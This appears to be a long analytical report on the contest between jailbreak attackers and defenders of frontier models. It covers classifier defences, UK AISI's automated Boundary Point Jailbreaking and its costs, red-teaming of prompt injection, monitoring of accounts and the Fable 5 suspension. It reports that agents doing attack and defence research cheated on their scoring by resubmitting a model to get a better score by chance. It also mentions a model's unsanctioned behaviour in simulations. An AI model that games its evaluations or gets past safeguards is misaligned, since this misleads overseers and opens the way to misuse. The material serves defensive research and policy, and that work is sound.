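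The organisers should compare the typical person with the typical run, the best person with the best run, and all 30 people as a group with all 30 runs. The group comparison matters because 30 people would bring different habits and ideas, while 30 runs of one agent might keep failing on the same scenarios. Reviewers who don't know whether a person or an agent wrote each attack could sort the successful attacks by the weakness they exploit and count the weaknesses that only people or only agents found. If people kept finding weaknesses that the agents missed, companies would have a good reason to keep employing human red-teamers even if the agents did better on average.

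A second part of the experiment should drop the list of scenarios, give both sides a complete system and ask them to find whatever could go wrong. This would test the advantage that Wallace and colleagues think people may have. This part would be harder to score, because reviewers would have to judge how serious each finding is.

Recruitment may be the hardest part. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, because the work has become more technical. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, so the organisers would do better to choose people by their past contest results than by their job titles.

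## Whether attackers or defenders are gaining

People who test safeguards often describe jailbreaking as an arms race, which implies that each side adapts to the other and that the effort needed to succeed changes as a result.

Suppose the school finds a phrasing that makes its maths tutor give finished answers, and blocks it. The pupils switch to another phrasing that would have worked all along, and the school blocks that too. This series of unrelated patches could go on for years without making finished answers any harder to get. It becomes an arms race when both sides change their methods in response to each other and finished answers do get harder to get. For example, the school might add a second model that checks every reply for finished answers. The pupils then need an afternoon instead of a minute to find something that gets past both models, and when they eventually manage it, the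 school starts comparing requests across the whole class.

The effort a jailbreak takes matters because attackers can succeed every time and still be losing ground, for example if a jailbreak that took ten minutes last year takes a week now.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a defence that changed what attackers had to do. Anthropic wrote a set of rules about which content is allowed, called a "constitution", and used it to generate training examples for classifiers that check both requests and replies. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training and less than 5% once the classifiers were added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bigger classifiers and more training data generally gave better results, so Anthropic could improve the defence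 by spending more on it.

A public contest was a harder test, because people could adapt to the defence. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that participants spent about 3,700 hours over seven days and held more than 300,000 conversations. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Four people got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and only one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

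The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, including inexperienced ones, so we can't use them to estimate how long a good attacker would need. But one full success is very little for that much effort, especially when UK AISI could break some other models in minutes.

The classifiers also hindered automated attacks, most of which need gradients, a classifier's confidence score or at least an informative reply from the target. Someone attacking a model behind Constitutional Classifiers learns only whether the system blocked the request. According to Davies and colleagues, nobody had publicly reported an automated attack that worked under these conditions, and the few known successes had all depended on people.

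### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

UK AISI developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking to fill this gap and published it in February 2026. The method learns from whether requests are blocked. Davies and colleagues ran it against the classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late November 2025 and against the input classifier that protected GPT-5 earlier that month. In both cases, they then tested the resulting attack on questions about biological misuse that they had not used to develop it.

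| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average rubric score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 attempts | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Cost of developing the jailbreak | about $330 | about $210 |
| Queries used | 660,000 | 800,000 |

With some basic prompting added to get fuller answers, the average against Constitutional Classifiers rose to 68%, and the best-of-50 score to 80.4%.

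The rubric checks each answer for specific technical details, so these figures are average scores and not success rates. The paper's averages exclude empty replies, a detail that AISI's own summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, omits. If half the replies had been empty, the average over all attempts against Constitutional Classifiers would have been under 13% instead of 25.5%.

The researchers used different questions for Anthropic and OpenAI, each set written to match that company's rules. The attack on Claude also had to get the answer past a classifier, whereas the attack on GPT-5 targeted a classifier that checks only the input. The table therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's defence was three times as good as OpenAI's.

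### What the $330 leaves out

Comparing 3,700 hours of human effort with $330 of automated queries is misleading because the $330 paid only for running a finished algorithm. Designing it took months, and a few months of a researcher's salary would cost far more than either run. The contest also used an earlier version of the classifiers than the one Davies and colleagues attacked.

The test used accounts that were exempt from bans, so it measured how well the classifiers worked without account enforcement. The paper acknowledges that the number of blocked requests would probably have ended the attempt on ordinary accounts. Even if the classifiers had blocked only one query in 100, the attack on Claude would have produced 6,600 blocked requests in the search for one jailbreak.

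Boundary Point Jailbreaking was also "fully automated" only in its attack on the classifiers. To stop the main model from refusing, the researchers used a separate jailbreak that a person had found. They regard getting past refusals as the easier part, which seems fair given how often people have broken refusal training.

The attack is also hard to copy. AISI reports that a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Outsiders would have less information, because the paper withholds some details. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and nothing in these results suggests that such attackers could now bypass them.

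A well-funded group, by contrast, could pay for the months of development, and each further jailbreak would then cost a few hundred dollars for as long as the algorithm kept working. Davies and colleagues expect it to keep working because, they argue, it exploits something basic about classifiers that a developer can't patch. If they are right, an attacker whose jailbreak is blocked need only run the algorithm again to find another, so the developer has to make the runs themselves harder. The researchers recommend batch-level monitoring, because hundreds of thousands of related queries are much easier to notice than any one of them.

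### How the companies responded

UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both companies reproduced it with the institute's help and developed measures against it. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had beaten the classifiers, and that the result would have qualified as a universal jailbreak under its bug bounty programme. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written examples.

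Anthropic's researchers presented a more efficient successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. The paper was probably not a response to the disclosure, because it came out so soon afterwards.

In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested a range of jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest deployed classifier at the time, which checks a request and its reply together. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past it on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on which of three Claude models answered, and reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. Other jailbreaks either were blocked more often or noticeably reduced the model's capabilities.

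Even the 92% is imprecise, because it comes from only 25 requests (the 95% interval runs from about 75% to 98%), but it is far too high for the classifier to count as a defence. Anthropic had known about the attack for at least four months, so improving the classifier had evidently not been enough. The test checked only whether the classifier would block each finished exchange, so it can't show whether Anthropic's other measures worked. If Anthropic had learned to spot the queries needed to develop such an attack, it might have stopped the attacker before the jailbreak was finished.

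This exchange fits the definition of an arms race because each step responds to the one before. The classifiers gave attackers so little information that older automated methods stopped working. UK AISI then built a method that needs less information but many queries, which gives defenders a reason to look for patterns across requests.

This arms race is unusual, though, because the attackers told the defenders what they had done and helped them respond. A criminal group would presumably have kept quiet, and Anthropic might have learned of the attack much later.

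### Time to jailbreak

UK AISI also records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak for each model it tests. Davies, who leads much of this work, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", but it is the nearest thing to a public record of how much effort a jailbreak takes.

| System | Kind of harm | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes, with a publicly known attack |
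| Leading system released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours, with a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Cyber | Often "within hours", in every round of testing |

The jump from ten minutes to seven hours is the main evidence that defenders have gained. UK AISI attributes the wider progress to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers find. But the institute doesn't name the two systems, so some of the jump may be due to differences between developers rather than progress over time.

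Differences of this size also exist among models available at the same time. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Someone who compared last year's result for biological misuse with this year's result for another kind of harm could find a thirtyfold drop in security even if nothing had changed.

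This makes the 2026 results hard to interpret. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the six-hour entry in the table, a universal jailbreak that the institute found for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Six hours is slightly less than seven, but the seven-hour figure was for biological misuse, where companies had concentrated their efforts. Six hours would be a large improvement if cyber misuse was among the categories that took ten minutes in 2025, but the institute has not said whether it was.

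Cyber misuse is probably harder to guard against. Security professionals make many of the same requests as criminals, and UK AISI notes that misuse is easier to guard against in areas with few legitimate uses. The monitoring figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fit this explanation. On deliberately difficult examples, the company's monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of cyber cases.

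The times also depend on the testers, who have been doing this for more than two years and keep getting better. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks. A model that takes today's team six hours might have taken the 2024 team several days. Flat times could therefore mean that both sides improved or that neither did. To find out which, the institute would have to try its current methods on an old model, or its old methods on a current one.

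Public benchmarks don't settle the question either. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in an earlier version. The benchmark's documentation warns against treating this difference as a gain for defenders, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. Three of the newer models gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked than when asked plainly. They may have learned to recognise the benchmark's attacks as attacks, which would not help much against a new one.

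Whether attackers or defenders are gaining depends on the attacker's skill and the model being attacked. Casual attackers are clearly worse off against the best-defended models than they were in 2024, because a publicly known attack is no longer likely to be enough. Experts now need hours rather than minutes to jailbreak these models for biological misuse, but they still succeed. Weakly defended models have improved much less, and many attackers can choose one of those instead.

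UK AISI argues that safeguards can be worth having even if experts always break them. Models with a given capability get cheaper to build over time, so dangerous abilities will probably spread to systems with weak safeguards eventually. Strong safeguards on the most capable models delay this, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. By that standard, defenders only need to keep the best models expensive to misuse until the preparations are done. Seven hours of expert time would cost only $700 at $100 an hour, although few people have the expertise.

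### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, two groups of testers appeared to reach opposite conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable public model. On 9 July, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing so far. Some of these let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and seemed to leave its abilities intact. But on 29 July, FAR.AI published a leaderboard reporting that it had found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

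Both results can be correct. A working jailbreak proves that the safeguards had a hole when the testers found it, while a failed search shows only that the method used didn't find one. FAR.AI's method was to recombine known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

UK AISI's testers also had information that a real attacker would not. OpenAI gave them the exact wording of the policy, let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and told them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This access can help testers find weaknesses quickly so that they can be fixed, but it also makes "within hours" a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. An outsider might take days or weeks, or might give up.

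By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. FAR.AI presumably tested the repaired version, so it may have been unable to find those jailbreaks. But UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, which was reasonable because it had succeeded in every round.

FAR.AI's results for the previous model suggest that its search can miss jailbreaks that experts find. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI had found one. OpenAI may have fixed that flaw as well before FAR.AI ran its attacks, so this doesn't prove that the search missed it. Still, GPT-5.5 is the second model with a clean leaderboard result in which experts have found a jailbreak, so it would be unwise to treat such a result as evidence that no jailbreak exists.

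FAR.AI's result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists attacks that need few resources and are built from known parts. UK AISI's result is better evidence of what a skilled team can do, but it applies only to a team with inside information. Nobody has published a test in which experts attacked the launched model with ordinary access and unlimited time, which would be closer to the situation that matters most.

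OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks before the launch shows how much defenders now spend. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, which would cost more than $700,000 even at $1 an hour. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none.

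The zero shows that the repair worked against that one attack, but an attacker who knew about the repair would try something else, and UK AISI's repeated successes suggest that other attacks were available. A company that only blocks each jailbreak as it turns up is still patching. OpenAI has done more than this, for instance by adding classifiers that use the model's internal activity. It has also used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models against prompt injection, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a sixfold reduction in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on direct prompt injections. OpenAI runs both the attack and the defence in that training, so it learns of every successful attack.

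OpenAI changed its approach again for its next model, Astra, and put more effort into the model's own refusals. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five. These tests covered only the model, without the classifiers around it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the attackers adapted to Astra. If they used attacks developed on earlier models, the improvement is probably smaller than it looks, as Nasr and colleagues found for other defences when they attacked them adaptively.

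A better comparison would be between the time UK AISI's experts need to break Astra's cyber safeguards and the six hours for GPT-5.5. The institute doesn't appear to have published a time for Astra. The posts listed on AISI's Red Team blog between August and late November 2026 are about Astra's unsanctioned behaviour in simulations and the reliability of monitoring.

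## What automated attacks mean for defence

The developer of a safeguard can run a research agent against it before an attacker does. *Claudini* argues that developers should have to do this before they claim that a new defence works. Withstanding the agent's attacks would be the minimum standard for any defence, and if a defence fails to meet it, "its robustness claims are not credible".

### The minimum-bar argument

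The argument has four premises.

1. To call a defence robust is to claim that it will hold against people who know about it and adapt their attacks to it.
2. A test that uses only a fixed set of older attacks can't support that claim.
3. A research agent can design attacks for a particular defence, at a cost most developers can afford.
4. Attackers can run the same agents.

A developer who hasn't tested a defence with an automated research agent shouldn't call it robust, because attackers can run the same test themselves.

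Few security researchers would dispute the first premise. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes an attacker who knows every technical detail of a defence except secret credentials.

There is also good evidence that fixed tests mislead, most of it from Nasr and colleagues. Tests of defences by He and colleagues on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, gave similar results. Averaged across the defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

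It is less clear that the test has to involve a research agent. In *Claudini*, GLM-5.1 did worse than a tuned version of the best earlier algorithm, so a defence that survived GLM-5.1 might still fall to a well-tuned conventional program. The premises support a slightly different rule, that a defence should face the strongest adaptive attack its developer can run. That attack will often come from a research agent, but developers should try tuned programs too.

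### Objections to the minimum bar

Research agents don't always need white-box access, and AutoRISE managed with only its targets' replies. *Claudini*'s agents, however, could compute gradients, which outsiders can't do for a hosted model. A company might fairly object to relying on such white-box tests, on the grounds that failing one has little bearing on its service.

Hosted services may also contain published parts. If a company puts GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B in front of a hosted model, for instance, attackers can download the same filter, develop an attack on their own copy and send only the finished attack to the service. The testing agent should therefore have at least as much access to each part of the system as a real attacker would.

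Another objection, that surviving one agent proves little, is correct but compatible with the argument, because a minimum bar is only a necessary condition for calling a defence robust. Companies will want to advertise a pass, though, so it matters how much evidence of robustness a pass provides.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, explain why it may be worth little. One working technique is enough to break a target, so its robustness depends on its weakest point. Let R_c be the share of scenarios the target survives when a determined attacker uses only techniques of class c. If a test covers only some classes, S, out of the full set C, then

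min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C,

and the test overstates the target's robustness unless S happens to include the weakest class. In one example they cite, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to a single technique. A free choice of techniques should be an advantage, so the general attacker had evidently missed a good deal.

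Adding a second agent may help less than hoped. In *Claudini*, Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6 independently arrived at the same basic idea. But two runs of Opus 4.6 against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B ended with very different methods, so even repeating a run with the same agent can produce a new method.

Developers can also have the attacker search for varied attacks. Damianakis and Psounis had theirs try every technique in a published classification of prompt injections. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, it found a successful attack for more than 90% of the techniques, while no other attacker in the comparison managed more than 65%. A developer who relied on one of the others would have missed working attacks for at least a quarter of the techniques.

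Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several models against an attacker that ran on Gemini 4 Argon. The most robust target, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but 66% when it had the maximum budget. Companies should therefore publish results at several budgets so that readers can use the one that fits the attacker they are worried about, which for the school's maths tutor is a pupil with a few free hours and for biological weapons may be a well-funded group.

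Defenders who fit their defence to the test are harder to deal with. If every new defence has to survive the same agent, developers will run that agent repeatedly during development, and may end up with a defence that stops little beyond the attacks that agent tends to use. Something like this has already happened with fixed attacks. Damianakis and Psounis point to SecAlign, whose designers trained it on two simple kinds of attack and reported that it resisted stronger ones, yet adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign.

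The remedy is to hold back an agent for testing, as researchers hold back test cases. A developer can improve a defence with one agent and then have someone else test it with another. The second agent should run a new search against the final version instead of replaying old attacks. Under these conditions the minimum bar seems reasonable, provided that developers also report which agents they used, what access the agents had and how many queries they made.

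### How attacks become defences

A search for weaknesses produces working attacks that the developer can use as training data. The developer trains the model to refuse the jailbreaks, and to ignore the prompt injections and carry on with the user's task. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find prompt injections that work on the agent in its Atlas browser, and later used GPT-Red in the same way.

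The training method in *SecPO* (2026) reduced the success rate of prompt injections against Qwen3.6-27B by about a factor of ten. The attacks that still succeeded took 227 queries on average, up from 109, and cost $34.90, up from $5.92. These averages leave out failed attacks, which an attacker also has to pay for, so the true cost per success probably rose by much more than a factor of six. But in 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

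Developers can also train a classifier on the attacks, which is usually quicker than changing the model, but the classifier needs regular updates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained one on a month of data and found that it eventually became ineffective as people's jailbreaks changed. Continual retraining helps with gradual change but may miss a completely new kind of attack, so the study also proposes checking the model's replies. Jailbreaks can look very different from one another, but a successful one produces a harmful reply when combined with a harmful request. By generating replies and checking them for toxic content, the researchers found 54 jailbreaks among nearly 20,000 prompts that had seemed harmless.

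Rapid response applies the same idea to a new class of attack. The company accepts that some attacks will get through at first, then identifies them and blocks the whole class as quickly as it can. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested how well this works when the defender has only a few examples. The researchers measured success against both the observed strategy and unseen variants of it, since attackers will modify a jailbreak that stops working. They also wanted to avoid refusing harmless requests, because a company can block any new attack by refusing nearly everything.

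Rapid response depends on speed. If attackers find a new class of jailbreak every T days and the company needs D days to block each one, the system is open for a share

D / T

of the time, as long as D is smaller than T. With a new class every 30 days and a two-day response, that is about 7%. If research agents found one every four days, it would be 50%, and the company would have to respond in about six hours to get back to 7%. The arithmetic assumes that the company notices each attack immediately and that its fix covers every variant, so the real share would be higher.

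### When thousands of attacks are one attack

An attack tool that finds fewer attacks can provide better training data for defence than one that finds more. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a Help Net Security article, describes an experiment with this result. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that were new to both.

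| | More productive tool | Less productive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Success of the best unseen attack after training | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack than the copy trained on fewer. It wasn't necessarily worse than an untrained model, since the team chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded there against the unprotected model.

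The numbers are fairly weak evidence. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 20-point gap has a 95% interval from about −1 to 39 points. The same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups, but if each set-up were equally likely to go either way, at least three would show it 31% of the time.

The proposed explanation is more convincing. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist a few tricks well and the others hardly at all.

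*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found the same narrowing in jailbreaks. One family of attacks produced 14.4% of an attacker's 541 successes early in training and 63.2% of its 5,616 successes late in training. Because the total had grown tenfold, the other families also produced more successes, and a developer could still pick a balanced training set from the successful attacks.

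Damianakis and Psounis cite two studies that bear more directly on the effect of redundancy. In one, adding attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. In the other, on jailbreaks, models resisted unseen attacks better when their training covered more skills, with the amount of training data held constant. The second result is more useful because it separates the effect of variety from that of quantity.

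To fix the problem, the team in Zorz's article sorted successful attacks by technique and gave the attack tool an extra reward for using a new one. They also trained the model to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After these changes, attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

The check on the user's request matters because a model can also resist prompt injection by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious. He and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve the problem, since the user's task still goes undone. The trained Qwen3-4B avoided this and completed 64.95% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 61.86% before training. These percentages match 63 and 60 of the 97 clean tasks in He and colleagues' tests, so the improvement may be only three tasks, though it is reassuring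 that the figure didn't fall.

### Automated alignment researchers

Agents can do the defender's research as well as the attacker's. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, work done for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open-weight models. These included complying with jailbreaks, following prompt injections, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

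Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the result on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result).

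Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero, however well it did on the others.

The agents closed 67% of the gap for jailbreaks and 79% for prompt injections. Across the ten problems, the share closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The jailbreak training also helped on a held-out benchmark with an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak and on a model nearly twice as large.

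The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of work on AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that point. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents would cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding the training hardware, while a researcher cost $150 an hour.

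This is weak evidence that the agents had better ideas, because they could see their scores and try again, and the winning method was the best of about 150. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The scoring also put the researchers at a disadvantage, because an idea that failed on a single benchmark got zero and its inventor couldn't repair it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. Anthropic treats the result as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. The study does show that an agent can cheaply test many plausible defences, which would be useful even if people had better ideas on average.

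The main gap in the jailbreak tests is the lack of a persistent attacker. The benchmarks used fixed collections of jailbreaks. Another test had a model invent new disguises for harmful requests in conversations of up to five turns, which improves on a fixed list, but a research agent could attempt much more in a night. By the minimum-bar argument, nobody should call these models robust yet. The obvious next experiment is to run an attacking agent against the defending agents, with each side working on the other's latest version.

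The defences may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their tests could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Their appendix shows that the winning methods' scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. No single drop was large enough to count as clear, but a fall on all ten problems is unlikely to be due to chance.

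The defending agents occasionally cheated, much as the attacking agents in *Claudini* did. A monitor caught this in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Batch-level monitoring

Better training and classifiers make each request more likely to get the right response. Batch-level monitoring instead looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, which makes it harder to search for an attack. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, made 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers in such a search.

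The simplest version counts how often each account triggers the classifier. Suppose the classifier flags half of these queries, and the company closes an account after 100 flags. Both figures are assumptions, since AISI's test accounts were exempt from bans and its summary doesn't give the share of queries flagged. The search would then need

660,000 × 0.5 / 100 = 3,300 accounts,

each of which would last for 200 queries. Even at a dollar per account, the accounts would cost ten times as much as the $330 that AISI spent on queries, and creating them would be a nuisance if each one required a different phone number or payment card.

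The result depends heavily on the share of queries flagged. If the classifier flagged only 1% of them, 66 accounts would be enough, and an organised group could easily get that many. Attackers can also spread their queries so thinly that no account reaches the limit. The company therefore needs to compare accounts as well as count flags. If it groups similar requests, it may notice the search even when the queries come from thousands of accounts.

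These defences don't protect a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, because the developer never receives the queries and so can't count them or close the attacker's account. An attacker can make 660,000 attempts or ten million, and pays only for the computing. The same is true of a downloadable classifier, even when a company uses it to guard a hosted model, because the attacker can do the whole search on a private copy. The company then receives only a few requests containing the finished attack, which may look like ordinary traffic.

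### False alarms

Honest users trigger classifiers too, especially if their work involves viruses, explosives or computer security. A rule that closes flagged accounts will close some of theirs.

Because attackers are rare, even an accurate rule for closing accounts can close mostly honest ones. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. If the rule catches 90 of the attackers and closes one honest account in 1,000, it will close about 1,000 honest accounts, or 92% of all the accounts it closes. These numbers are invented, since AI companies have published little about how often they close accounts by mistake.

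A stricter limit may not be worth the harm to legitimate users. Halving the limit from 100 flags to 50 would double the number of accounts the attacker needs, from 3,300 to 6,600, but it would also shut out a security consultant whose legitimate work triggers 70 flags. Companies can reduce this harm by checking the identity of professionals in sensitive fields and giving them a higher limit, or by having a person review each account before closing it.

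Providers can also limit an account's requests instead of closing it. Most people would barely notice a limit of 100 requests a day, and those who did could ask for a review. At that rate, a search of 660,000 queries would take 18 years from one account, or a little over two months from 100 accounts.

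## How severe a jailbreak is

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest public model because of a report that researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and customers lost access for nearly three weeks. Anthropic considered the finding minor, while the government treated it as a threat to national security. Ordinary software flaws had an established severity scale, but jailbreaks had nothing comparable. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for them.

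### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

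Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

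Late that afternoon, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

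The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had not bypassed anything, because they had asked for ordinary defensive work that security teams need every day. She believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the report. She told a journalist quoted in Willison (2026) that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

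Anthropic's view was slightly different. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and by the end of the month it was describing it as a minor one. The difference comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. The school with the maths tutor might do the same by blocking every message that quotes an exercise in full. A pupil who gets such a message past the filter and receives only a hint has beaten the filter, but hasn't obtained anything the school wanted to withhold.

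Moussouris is probably right that this wasn't a jailbreak, if a jailbreak has to produce help that the safeguards exist to prevent. But Amazon's researchers did get past a block that Anthropic meant to hold, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a blocked request is really prohibited or only falls within the safety margin.

The company's usage wasn't consistent either. Responding to a separate claim about Fable 5 in June, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That definition rules out minor jailbreaks. It seems better to define jailbreaks broadly and rate their severity separately, so that people can agree that one happened even if they disagree about how much it matters.

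Anthropic's main evidence that the finding was minor came from tests of other models. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Amazon found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested.

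This is good evidence about the particular flaws in the report. Anthropic describes the ones it saw demonstrated as already known, minor and relatively simple, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them. It is less clear whether the technique would have worked on a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Neither company appears to have published the test that would settle this, which is to try the technique on harder flaws that the weaker models miss.

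The government may have been more worried about that possibility than about the flaws in the report. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. A person familiar with the government's thinking also complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the directive by promptly fixing the problem or pausing.

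Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the extra false alarms support her second prediction.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security has had a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades. It scores each flaw from 0 to 10, and vendors and governments can use the scores to decide which flaws to address first. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, an equivalent for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. Anthropic is developing the scale, which has four axes, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

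| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
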